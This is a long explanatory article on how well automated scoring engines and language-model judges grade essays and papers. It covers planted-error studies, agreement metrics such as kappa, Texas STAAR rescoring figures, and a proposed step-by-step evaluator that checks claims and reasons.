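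These judgments have the same weakness as passage C. They seemed legally sound to the committee at first, but not on closer reading. The study also shows that a reference answer does not guarantee accurate grading, because GPT-4o had the correct analysis and still missed what was wrong. To use the analysis, it had to work out whether each provision in the judgment supported the point it was attached to, which takes more than matching phrases.

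Three judgments are a very small sample, though, and GPT-4o was already an old model when the study appeared. In *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's o1 came closer to the examiners' marks when it graded people's answers to three real Brazilian bar exams. It gave the same totals as the examiners in criminal law, a perfect 10, and in labour law, but it gave the civil law exam 7.5 when the examiners gave it 6.1. It was too generous on the essays in particular, but by much less than in the Polish study.

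One possible reason is that people wrote the Brazilian answers. Candidates who write like lawyers have usually studied law, so a grader that relies partly on style will often grade them correctly. A language model can write in legal style while getting the law wrong, so its style is not good evidence that its answer is correct. The two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation.

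*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that reaches an acceptable conclusion but omits the provision that decides the case, a good-faith exception in Section 1023/1. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro all noted the omission in their comments, but they still gave the answer 5.5, 6 and 5.5, which placed it in a band for a correct conclusion with acceptable reasoning.

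One human examiner gave the answer a 1 because it left out the decisive provision, but the other two gave it a 7 and an 8, higher than any of the models did. So this is a poor example of models being too lenient. The models had the relevant knowledge. The disagreement was over how many points to deduct for the omission, and the experts differed more than the models did.

### Full marks for the grader's own essays

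Karjus and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 write 20 essays for the grade 12 exam and then mark them. It gave 19 of them 27 out of 27 points, and the last one 26 because of spelling errors. The same grader gave real students an average of 18.2, while human markers gave them 13.95. Of 764 student essays, one human marker gave full marks to seven and the other to two, and no essay got full marks from both.

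This does not prove that the grader overrates fluent writing, because nobody else marked the 20 essays and they may have been very good. The prompt for writing them included the rubric's nine criteria, reworded as advice. The researchers conclude only that the rubric describes qualities that a language model can reliably produce.

Language models may also favour their own work. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026), seven models wrote projects and marked their own and each other's. On average, a model gave its own final version about 9 percentage points more than the other models gave it. Those models are much newer than GPT-4.1, and they were marking data science projects rather than school essays. If a bias of that size applied to the Estonian essays, it would account for two or three of the 27 points, and the essays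 would still score well above the average student's.

### Errors planted on purpose

The cleanest way to test whether a grader checks content is to put a known error into a good text and see how the mark changes. Alexander did this in the autumn of 2026 with a paper on earthquakes and the code behind it. He made seven copies with one fault each, and seven models marked every copy three times using a rubric with 26 criteria. The table gives the results for six of the faults and four of the graders, in percent.

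| Planted fault | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Haiku 4.5 | All seven graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Random numbers presented as downloaded data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 14 |
| Model lacks an adjustment that the paper claims | 77 | 77 | 97 | 100 | 90 |
| Headline result is wrong | 82 | 87 | 100 | 100 | 92 |
| Tests that test nothing | 80 | 88 | 98 | 100 | 92 |
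| Wrong source named for the data | 83 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 93 |
| Association presented as cause | 85 | 86 | 100 | 100 | 93 |

A false main result lowered the paper's score by three points on average. Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models in the study, took off no points for it and scored the paper that confuses association with cause slightly higher than the original. Differences this small are mostly noise, since the same grader's marks for the same project differed by almost 4 points between attempts.

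Six of the seven graders gave the copy with fabricated data 0 every time, which shows that they can detect a serious fault. But the rubric has a rule that any use of generated data in the paper means 0 overall, and it has no such rule for a false headline. A grader that found the false headline would take a few points off only one or two criteria, so the low penalty is partly due to the rubric. The graders also saw the source files without the finished PDF, so some may have had no printed result to compare with the headline.

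Strictness did not help the models much in distinguishing true papers from false ones either. When Alexander had the same models mark 56 real student projects, GPT-6 Sol scored them 48 points lower out of 100 than human teaching assistants had, and Opus 5.5 scored them 41 points lower. Yet GPT-6 Sol took off 5 points for the false headline, and Opus 5.5 took off none.

A mark alone does not show whether a grader found the error or why it took points off. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) scores judges by the reasons they give, because a judge can easily flag a text for the wrong reason. Studies of automated peer review similarly check whether the written comments identify the planted error.

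*ProReviewer* (2026) tested automated reviewers on 115 scientific papers, each with one altered finding, result or conclusion. Three systems that prompt Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, to write reviews listed the error among the paper's weaknesses in only 15% to 21% of cases. The best system, a much smaller model trained for the task, reached 27%. In some of the cases it missed, the error appeared in its working notes but not in its final review. This resembles the gap de Langis and colleagues found between models' internal states and their ratings.

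In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) got much better results from newer models. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several models and two commercial review tools between March and June 2026.

| System | Errors found, out of 100 | Comments made |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
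| Refine.ink (commercial tool) | 57 | 305 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with thinking | 52 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3 (commercial tool) | 30 | 125 |

In Litvak's first version, the models found nearly every error, so he made the errors subtler, often by deleting text. No surface check could have found 71 of the errors in the revised version.

Litvak points out that the table also has a weakness, because nobody checked whether the comments that didn't identify planted errors were right. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to find 71 planted errors. Many of the other comments may concern real flaws in the original papers, but some are probably false alarms. The systems that found more errors generally made more comments, and a marker who objected to everything would find every mistake but also unfairly criticize sound work.

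Together, the systems found 93 of the errors. The seven that they all missed were omissions. In one case, Litvak had removed a paper's statements about preregistration and about reporting all measures and exclusions, so the researchers could have selected their results. A marker can check a false statement that is on the page, but can miss an omission without knowing what such a paper should contain. The same difficulty arises with an unstated warrant, or with an essay on the causes of a war that leaves out the main one.

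Different models can make the same mistakes, even though the total of 93 suggests that they miss different things. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 92 mistakes that another type of automatic judge made on HealthBench, a collection of medical answers with rubrics. Three language models repeated the mistake in 55.8% of their verdicts, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. Finding errors is a different task from applying a rubric. Pooling comments also keeps anything that even one system finds, whereas a median or a majority vote keeps a mistake that most of the judges share.

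Knowledge of the field again seems to make a difference in the largest of these tests. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues' *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) compared twelve review systems on 357 errors planted in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The researchers' own system retrieves the cited papers and checks what they report, which gave it a lead in finding false claims about citations. It had no such lead on the machine learning papers, where the best single language model did about as well without looking anything up. The researchers say this is because the models appear to know the machine learning literature better.

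## Why agreement with human markers does not settle the matter

Few people test a scoring engine by planting errors in essays. Its defenders usually argue that its marks match human marks. When Texas schools complained about the automated scoring of state tests, *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, from the regional school service centre ESC Region 13, replied that the engine matched human markers at least as often as they matched each other. How much this proves depends on how one measures agreement and on what the human markers reward.

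### Measuring agreement

*Exact agreement* is the percentage of essays to which two markers give the same mark. *Agreement within one point* also counts the essays on which they differ by a single point. Both figures can be high simply because most essays get middling marks. Suppose human markers give 25% of essays a 3, 45% a 4 and 20% a 5. A program that gives every essay a 4 will have 45% exact agreement with them and 90% agreement within one point.

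*Quadratic weighted kappa* corrects for this by comparing the disagreements with those that chance would produce:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays that get mark i from one marker and mark j from the other. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if the two sets of marks were unrelated, and k is the number of marks on the scale. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the program that always gives a 4 scores 0. Because the weight w squares the difference, one disagreement of five points counts as much as 25 disagreements of one point.

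### Five essays in a thousand

Suppose 1,000 students each write an essay, and five of the essays are fluent nonsense. A human marker gives each of those five a 1 out of 6. Two programs then mark all 1,000 essays. They give identical marks to the 995 sensible ones, matching the human marker on 597 and differing by one point on 398. But the first program gives each nonsense essay a 1, while the second gives each a 6.

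| | Nonsense gets a 1 | Nonsense gets a 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 60.2% | 59.7% |
| Agreement within one point | 100% | 99.5% |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.81 | 0.75 |

(The kappas assume that the marks for the 995 sensible essays average 4, with a standard deviation of 1, for the person and the programs alike.)

The second program gives full marks to all the nonsense and loses only half a percentage point of exact agreement, the most it could lose, because the five nonsense essays make up 0.5% of the total. Kappa falls further, to 0.75, but that is still respectable. Texas flags an essay question if its scoring engine's kappa is below 0.7, according to the Texas Education Agency's technical report on the engine, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*.

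Nonsense of this kind is probably much rarer in real exams. ETS's BABEL detector flagged only about one in 4,800 real essays. The comparison may also exclude such essays. Human markers in Texas can give an answer a special code, such as "off topic" or "indecipherable", instead of an ordinary mark, and the agency removes coded answers before calculating agreement. If the marker had coded the five essays, the two programs would have had identical results.

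Small samples can also miss nonsense essays. If five essays in 1,000 are nonsense, a random sample of 200 has more than a one-in-three chance of containing none. At that rate, collecting 100 examples from ordinary exams would take about 20,000 essays, whereas BABEL can generate 100 quickly. A rare failure therefore needs its own test, with the result reported separately from overall agreement. Such a test shows how the engine handles nonsense, but not how often students write it.

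### Reliability and validity

Testing specialists call a mark *reliable* if a student would get the same mark in a repeat of the assessment, and *valid* if it measures what the examiners want to measure, known as the construct. *The black box of AI assessment*, by Christodoulou and Wheadon, gives the example of a ten-word spelling test. Any two markers will agree on the score, but it is a poor measure of how well a pupil writes.

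A program that marks by word count is perfectly reliable, but it gives passages A and C the same mark every time.

Agreement with human markers is evidence that a program's marks are valid if the human marks are valid, and only for essays like the ones compared. Christodoulou and Wheadon add that validity can decline as teaching changes. If a program rewards long-windedness, teachers will eventually teach pupils to be long-winded, and a study of essays written before that change would not reveal it.

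An engine can agree with human raters better than they agree with each other, as e-rater did on GRE essays (a correlation of .80 against .74). Random error in the human marks could explain this without e-rater being the better judge. Suppose each mark is the average that many raters would give the essay, plus some random error. A program fitted to many raters' marks averages out much of that error, while a second rater's mark adds new error. Under this assumption, a program that predicted the average perfectly would correlate with a single rater at √.74, or about .86. E-rater's .80 is below that, so it could still be missing something that raters as a group care about.

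Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises Texas on its tests, made a similar case for automated scoring as an expert witness. In testimony quoted in the Fifteenth Court of Appeals' *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025), he said that the engine predicts what human graders would do better than another human would. His claim is about predicting marks, so its value depends on what graders reward.

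### Long essays and wrong facts

In March 2005 Les Perelman, who later helped build BABEL, went to a conference panel on the new essay in the SAT, an American college admissions test. Human markers gave each 25-minute essay a mark from 1 to 6. Perelman told Connecticut Public (2005) that he could guess the sample essays' marks from their length before reading a word. He then counted the words in the essays and compared the counts with the marks. He said the correlation was the highest he had ever seen in test data.

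Perelman then checked the other graded samples that the College Board, which runs the SAT, had made public. Winerip reported this work in the newspaper article *SAT Essay Test Rewards Length and Ignores Errors* (2005). *Brevity Is the Deathknell for a Good SAT Score* (2005), a blog post that quotes the article, lists 15 essays from a book for schools, 23 from the board's website and 16 that the board used to train markers. The shortest essays, at about 100 words, got a 1, and the longest, at about 400, got a 6. Perelman estimated that grading by length alone would give the right mark over 90% of the time.

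That figure probably overstates the effect of length in ordinary marking. The board had chosen these essays to illustrate each mark, so they were likely to be clear cases. In studies of other essay tests, the correlation between word count and mark averages in the .60s, so length accounts for somewhat more than a third of the variation.

Perelman also found that even the best essays contained factual errors. One with a perfect 6 said the American Civil War's effect on the nation began with the "firing of two shots at Fort Sumter in late 1862." The bombardment took place in April 1861, lasted 33 hours and involved about 4,000 shot and shells. The College Board told Perelman that markers did not penalize incorrect facts.

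The markers had therefore followed their instructions. The rule is defensible, because students could not look anything up and the board wanted to test their writing. But nothing in these marks would have trained an engine to detect the wrong date, and an engine that ignored facts completely could still have agreed closely with the markers.

### Readers who skim

Markers can also miss errors that they are supposed to penalize. In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, Constantin (2019) describes reading sample texts by GPT-2 that looked normal when she skimmed them. She found the errors when she concentrated, including a unicorn that is named for its single horn but has four horns in the next sentence, and a morning on which "the day turned to dusk". Some of her acquaintances found nothing wrong even when she asked them to look for flaws.

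Her attention also depended on the subject. She found a sample about Spanish history obviously absurd, but saw nothing wrong with one about video games, which don't interest her. This fits the argument that judging content takes knowledge, but the reader must also make the effort to use it. A marker with a large pile of essays may not make that effort for every sentence.

Constantin quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who argues in "Better Babblers" that much human speech needs little understanding either. After eighteen years of grading essays, he thinks the median student mostly learns "low order correlations", such as which words go together and which combinations sound good. He calls speech that relies on them "babbling". It can have some meaning, but an audience that doesn't know the subject often mistakes it for deeper understanding. Hanson says that when the right answer to an exam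 question differs from the one these correlations suggest, most students get it wrong.

A student who wrote passage C might know that "metaphor", "Juliet", "sun" and "star" belong together without knowing how. An ordinary question about metaphor may not expose this, since the student can repeat the teacher's sentence in the right order without understanding it.

Neither essay reports an experiment or studies trained examiners. One reader replied to Constantin that GPT-2's text seemed obviously incoherent, and most of Kabra and colleagues' 200 volunteers lowered their marks for essays with added falsehoods. So people can notice such errors when they look for them. But agreement between two examiners does not show how often examiners miss them under time pressure, because both may have skimmed.

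### An engine that copies its markers

The makers of a scoring engine can reply that it does what they built it to do. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) states that the state's engine learns to "emulate" human markers, and requires it to agree with them as often as they agree with one another. If the markers reward length and overlook wrong dates, an engine that emulates them accurately will do the same. On this view, critics should complain about the rubric or how much time markers get, rather than about the engine.

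This is a good answer to the charge that the engine is faulty. It also means abandoning the claim that agreement shows the marks are valid, because the engine's marks can only be as valid as the human marks.

But this defence covers only errors that human markers also make, because an engine copies their marks without copying how they arrive at them. Even a hurried reader will usually see that a BABEL essay is gibberish, yet e-rater gave such essays 5s and 6s, which no marker had taught it to do.

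### Texas

The Texas Education Agency began using its engine in December 2023 to mark written answers on the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), the state's school tests. The engine measures grammar, spelling, sentence variety and paragraphing, along with other features the agency describes only as "associated with response meaning". Essays get up to 10 points, six for ideas and four for conventions such as spelling.

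The engine marks every answer, and people then mark about a quarter of them. If a person has marked an answer, the human mark counts. The agency picks some of these answers at random. Others go to a person because they are unusual or because the engine's mark has a low *confidence* value, an estimate of how likely it is to match a human mark. An answer full of words that were missing from the engine's training essays counts as unusual, so a BABEL essay would probably reach a human marker, but Passage D might not because it uses everyday words.

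A school that doubts a mark can ask for a person to mark the answer again. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports 64,489 such requests for the reading tests in spring 2026, up from 21,620 a year earlier and 2,758 in spring 2024. The state raised more than 13,300 scores. Computers had given 58% of those scores and people the other 42%.

An agency spokesperson, Jake Kobersky, replied that marking everything by hand would take four to five times as many people, cost another $15 million to $20 million a year and delay the results. He said the present system "keeps human judgment at the center of scoring". San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) adds that less than 0.5% of the written answers changed. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because schools requested rescoring for no more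 than about 2% of the more than 3.2 million students who took the tests.

The computers' 58% share of the raised scores does not show that they were less accurate than people, either. If computers gave about three quarters of all the original marks, human scores were raised about twice as often per answer marked. But this doesn't show that people were less accurate, because the agency sends them the unusual and borderline answers, on which any two markers are more likely to differ. A fair comparison would also need the number of requests about each kind of mark.

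The rules for rescoring make increases likely no matter who marked first. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) explains that a score can go up or stay the same, but cannot go down. Suppose two equally good markers agree on 60% of answers, and each gives the higher mark on 20%. If the second re-marks the first one's answers under this rule, 20% of the scores go up and none go down. In spring 2026, about 21% of rescore requests led to a higher score. That figure also depends on which answers schools send in, so its closeness to 20% is partly luck, but increases on this scale can happen without a bad first marker.

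Schools pay $50 for each rescoring request that leaves the score unchanged, so they have good reason to choose carefully which essays to submit. By late July 2025, 28% of that year's requests had led to a higher score. The share was lower in 2026, after the number of requests had tripled, as we would expect if schools had started with the most promising cases. A Texas Education Agency official told one superintendent that the score changes reflect "the inherent variability in evaluating writing" and are not specific to automated scoring. Since December 2025, the agency has automatically rescored essays when a student is within one point of the next performance level, according to its *Updated December 2025 STAAR Administration Reporting Events*.

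Several school districts had already argued in court that the engine was unreliable. The Fifteenth Court of Appeals ruled against them in July 2025, largely because they had no expert witness to contradict the state's. The court noted that rescoring can show whether the engine and a person agree, "but not necessarily which one was 'right.'" That is correct, but the same limit applies to the agency's own agreement figures.

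Some of the rescoring results are harder to explain as ordinary variation. In 2025 Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring, and 85% came back with higher scores. Nearly 40% gained at least four points out of 10. Across the state, about 70% of the third-grade tests that schools submitted gained points. Schools' careful selection of tests could explain some of this, but a borderline case would produce a difference much smaller than four points. Something seems to have gone wrong in the marking of those tests, but the published figures don't show what it was.

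To find out which marker is more accurate, the agency could take a random sample of answers and have several experts mark each one without seeing the earlier marks. The experts would have to be free to give lower marks than the originals as well as higher ones. Appeals cannot replace such a study, and they are especially poor at finding fluent nonsense, because no school will pay $50 to complain that a student's empty essay scored too high.

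### Judges that compare essays

Christodoulou and Wheadon work for No More Marking, a company that assesses schoolwork by *comparative judgement*. A judge reads two essays and decides which is better, and a statistical model turns many such decisions into a score for each essay. The company has used AI judges alongside human ones for about a year. Two judges who guessed would agree 50% of the time. On creative writing, two people agree about 85% of the time, while an AI judge and a person agree 82–83% of the time.

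The evidence for the AI judges goes beyond agreement with human markers. Pupils' scores should rise with age, quickly at first and then more slowly, and a pupil who does well in one session should usually do well in the next. The AI judges' scores follow both patterns, which is evidence that they track something stable about pupils. But older children generally write more, and a child who writes a lot in one session will probably do so in the next, so a program that counted words might produce similar patterns. Comparing essays of equal length would test whether length explains the results.

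Christodoulou reads the largest disagreements after every assessment. She reports that most come from people pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting. In those cases the AI judge was right, but an agreement figure would count its decision as an error.

She has also tried to think of ways to get an undeserved top mark from the AI judges, and has found none that she believes would work. This is encouraging because she knows the system well, but thinking of attacks is a much weaker test than trying them. She and Wheadon acknowledge that the judges still struggle with writing unlike their training data, and they plan to run tests modelled on adversarial attacks against facial recognition. For now, people make 10% of the judgements, so that a person sees every piece of writing twice.

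Children's stories are also an easier case than passage C, because a story can invent its own facts. An AI judge that agrees with people about stories may or may not detect a false explanation. To find out, the company would need to test it on pairs of factual essays that differ in accuracy.

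## Building an evaluator that checks content

Most of the parts for an evaluator that checks content already exist. The design in this table orders them by the resources they need, from least to most.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Screen | The essay and the question | Flags, but no marks | Flags good essays with unusual vocabulary |
| 2. Split | The essay | A list of claims, with the reasons given for them | Tidies up nonsense or leaves it out |
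| 3. Check claims | Each claim, and a reference answer, rubric or sources | True, false or undecided, with evidence | The reference is wrong or doesn't cover the claim |
| 4. Check reasons | Each claim and its stated reason | Whether the reason would support the claim | The grader accepts a reason for being on topic |
| 5. Report | The results so far | Separate scores for structure and content | Somebody averages the two |
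| 6. Refer | Flagged and undecided cases | A decision by a person who knows the subject | Confident mistakes never reach the person |

The evidence for this design covers the separate steps but not the whole sequence, in which errors accumulate. If four steps were each right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all four would be right for only about 81% of essays.

### Screening and splitting

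Surface checks take very little computation, so they can run on every essay, but they should only raise flags, as e-rater's advisories do. A check for unexplained pronouns would flag passage B, where "her" comes before any mention of Juliet. All four passages pass a topic check, but that check would flag the good answer about the London Underground map, which shares no counted words with the question. Because good answers can be flagged, a flag should send the essay to a human reader, not lower the student's mark.

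A language model then splits the essay into claims. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a procedure in which the model does five things:

1. It splits each sentence into claims that each state one thing.
2. It replaces pronouns and incomplete names with full ones.
3. It restores relations of time, cause and comparison that the split has removed.
4. It adds any context that a claim needs.
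5. It checks that each claim is concrete enough to verify.

Passage A should come out as four claims:

- A metaphor describes one thing as another.
- The line "Juliet is the sun" is a metaphor.
- Juliet is a person and not a star.
- The line "Juliet is the sun" means that Romeo's world turns around Juliet.

The model should also record that the third claim is the student's reason for the second. B gives the same list, so its order has no effect on the later content checks. C differs only in the third claim, which says that Juliet is a star and not a person. The model should keep the quotation marks, because if it lists "Juliet is the sun" as the student's belief, a fact-checker will mark it as false.

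Models are good at splitting tidy text into claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 machine-written answers. Only one claim misreported the answer, and 13 were hard to understand on their own. Students write less tidily than machines, so the error rate for school essays is probably higher.

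Passage D is harder to split into claims. A model might tidy "a person lies in the realm of the world" into "people live in the world", which is true. The prompt in *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026), a study of argument structure, guards against similar tidying by instructing the model not to reconstruct an argument that the text does not make, and to answer "none" if there isn't one. Methods such as VeriScore, which extracts only verifiable claims according to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), carry another risk. They might extract no claims from D, and the evaluator would then find nothing false. The evaluator should therefore also report how much of the essay it could not turn into checkable claims.

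### Checking claims against a reference answer or a rubric

A reference answer takes little work, since a teacher writes it once for each question. With passage A as the reference, a model can confirm every claim in B and reject the third claim in C. It can't verify the Underground answer, because A contains nothing about maps.

An expert's rubric allows more varied answers because it lists what an answer has to do without specifying how. For the metaphor question, the criteria might be that the answer shows the line is not literally true, that its reading fits the play, and that everything it says about Juliet and the sun is correct. The Underground answer could meet all three criteria, but C would fail the last one.

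In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much such rubrics help. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers to requests on subjects such as science and programming, favouring pairs that would mislead a careless judge, for example because the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Experts wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers. The table shows how often some of the judges picked the better answer.

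| Judge | No rubric | Rubric written by the model | Rubric written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Without a rubric, even strong models did little better than the 50% expected from guessing on these deliberately difficult pairs. They were much better at applying good criteria than at coming up with them. Having a model write more criteria or revise them barely helped.

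Showing the model expert rubrics for similar questions helps, according to *RubricRAG* (2026), but the rubrics it writes are still not as good as the experts'. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) is a newer attempt to close the gap. For now, a person who knows the subject should write the rubric or at least correct it. Zhang and colleagues used two annotators and a senior reviewer per rubric, which is a lot of work for a question one teacher sets once. In a national exam, the work per essay is very small because so many essays share the same rubric.

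Rubrics fail when a good answer does something their writer did not expect. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. One answer asks for the rate, and the other assumes 3% and calculates a result. The first answer did better under the human rubric, but the second did better under a model's rubric, which was written on the assumption that a good answer would contain a number. A student who points out that an exam question is based on a mistake could lose marks in the same way.

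Even a good rubric doesn't guarantee a good judgement. In one example, a model judge wrote that an answer failed a required criterion, then chose it anyway because its explanation was better. A program can prevent this by applying the required criteria itself after the judge has assessed each one.

Some writing tasks have no right answer, so a rubric may be the only way to evaluate them. In *R2-Write* (2026), three language models used rubrics to evaluate 100 pieces of creative writing and reports, and three experts who reviewed these evaluations agreed with 90.3% of them. But the experts saw the models' scores and reasons, which may have made them more likely to agree.

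### Checking claims against sources

No rubric can anticipate every fact a student might bring in, such as the date of the attack on Fort Sumter. When the rubric doesn't cover a claim, the evaluator has to search for sources and judge whether they support it.

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) compared several programs that do this, using 621 claims from machine-written research reports in fields such as public health and environmental engineering. All the programs in this table used the language model GPT-4.1.

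| Program | Correct verdicts | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | Negligible |
| FIRE | 58.5% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4% | $1.16 |

The cheapest programs judge short extracts from search results, while DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own program, asks detailed questions about whole documents. With GPT-5, it got 87.2% right. At the prices in the table, checking all the claims in a 20-claim essay would cost about $23 if they were checked one at a time, or about $4 in groups of ten. School essays mostly contain simpler claims, so the cheapest programs would probably do better on them than they did here.

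GPT-Researcher, which cost 18 cents a claim, accepted nearly all the well-supported claims, but a third of the claims it accepted were unsupported. Huang and colleagues think it too readily accepted sources on roughly the right topic, which is the same weakness the topic check has.

Support from a single source doesn't establish that a claim is true. Huang and colleagues warn that a cited paper may be outdated, disputed or chosen because it takes one side.

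A checker can get a claim wrong even when it has all the evidence it needs. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested whether more searching helps by following the evidence for 293 claims through a checker built on a small open model. When they first gave it small collections in which the evidence was easy to find, it wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims, though it had all the evidence for 33 of them. For one claim, about Labor Day, the model's reasoning correctly showed that the claim was false, but its verdict was "supported". Because the two didn't match, a safety rule changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

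When the checker had to search full collections, including about twenty million Wikipedia passages, its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points. Extra rounds of searching did not recover the loss. An evaluator should therefore record both the evidence it found and the conclusions it drew, so that its designers can tell whether to repair the search or the reasoning.

### Checking the reasons

An answer can consist entirely of true claims and still explain nothing. Suppose a student writes that "Juliet is the sun" is a metaphor because Romeo says it at night. The line is a metaphor, and Romeo does say it at night, but the time of day isn't what makes it a metaphor. A fact-checker that checks each claim separately would give this answer full marks.

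Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a large test around this weakness. They took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, split each into events, and had a language model retell the same events in a different order. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. Every event in the altered version happened, but it puts the outing with John first, which falsely suggests that the outing provoked the violence.

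Each checker's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen faithful text above a randomly chosen misleading one. FActScore, which checks facts separately, scored 50%, the same as guessing. GPT-4o-mini, the model FActScore was using, scored 64% when it compared the whole text with the source. Current models would very likely do better than GPT-4o-mini, but a stronger model would not fix a method that checks each fact alone, because no single fact in the misleading texts is wrong.

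So the evaluator should ask two questions about every stated reason: is it true, and would it support the claim if it were true?

| Answer | Is the reason true? | Would it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B: because Juliet is a person and not a star | Yes | Yes |
| C: because Juliet is a star and not a person | No | No |
| Because Romeo says it at night | Yes | No |
| D: because a person lies in the realm of the world | Unclear | No |

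The second question needs a clear standard. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) found that one set of instructions for human fact-checkers left unclear whether evidence must prove a claim to "support" it or only be consistent with it. If consistency is enough, the fact that Romeo speaks at night supports almost any claim.

Another common problem is evidence that supports only a weaker claim than the one made. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested whether language models could back up medical statements with exact quotations. For most models, nearly all the quotations gave at least partial support, but the share of claims with full support ranged from 33.8% to 79.0%. Some claims changed "should" to "must" or applied a finding about people with diabetes to all patients. Students exaggerate in the same way, and a grader that only looks for related evidence will miss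 it.

### Separate scores and a human reader

The four passages now have different results.

| Passage | Structure | Content | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (sound) | High | High | The student gets both scores |
| B (shuffled) | Lower | High | The student gets both scores and a note about the order |
| C (false) | High | Low | The student gets both scores, with the false reason marked |
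| D (nonsense) | Middling | None found | A person reads it |

Averaging the two scores would undo much of this work. If C gets 5 out of 5 for structure and 1 for content, its average is 3, the same as an answer that is mediocre in both. An exam that needs a single mark can use a cap instead, so that an essay that fails on content can't pass overall. *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) represents rubrics as short computer programs, partly because a program can contain penalties and overrides that a weighted sum cannot.

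The last step is to send D to a person, along with anything the evaluator flagged or could not decide. This step should also include a random sample of the cases the evaluator judged with high confidence, because otherwise nobody will discover the mistakes among them.

How well a person checks claims depends heavily on what they are given. Huang and colleagues asked specialists with PhD-level training to check claims in their own fields, and hid among them 143 claims whose correctness the researchers already knew. Working alone, the specialists got 60.8% of these right. Since 120 of the 143 contained planted errors, they could have scored 84% by rejecting everything, so they must have believed many false claims. After three rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from increasingly strong programs, they reached 90.9%. Specialists who had been right when the program was wrong usually kept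 their answer, so they were not simply deferring to the programs.

A reviewer should therefore see the disputed claim and the evidence for and against it, not just the essay. This is still slow work. Building Huang and colleagues' full collection of 944 claims took more than 400 hours of expert time.

### Is the extra machinery worth it?

The best argument against such an elaborate design comes from RAND, an American research organization. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways of building a language-model grader:

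- *Single rubric*: one prompt contains the instructions, the rubric, the question and the answer.
- *Metaprompting*: a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail, and the grader uses the new version.
- *List of items*: the grader judges each required item in a separate call, and a program adds up the results.
- *Split criteria*: a model breaks the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and a program finds weights for them using machine-written practice answers.
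- *Prompt optimization*: a program called DSPy tries many versions of the prompt and keeps the one that works best on the practice answers.

The essay task used 235 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. The biology task used 48 machine-written answers to specialized questions. Three biologists with doctorates had marked these answers against lists of up to 22 items. The table gives the average distance between the grader's mark and the experts', as a percentage of the scale, so lower is better.

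| Method | Essays, GPT-4.1 | Essays, GPT-4o mini | Biology, GPT-4.1 | Biology, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 13.4 | 12.9 | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| Metaprompting | 13.1 | 15.2 | 12.9 | 18.4 |
| List of items | – | – | 14.4 | 14.8 |
| Split criteria | 13.6 | 16.7 | – | – |
| Prompt optimization | 20.2 | 30.0 | 12.2 | 20.4 |
| People without expertise | 15.9 | 15.9 | 18.7 | 18.7 |

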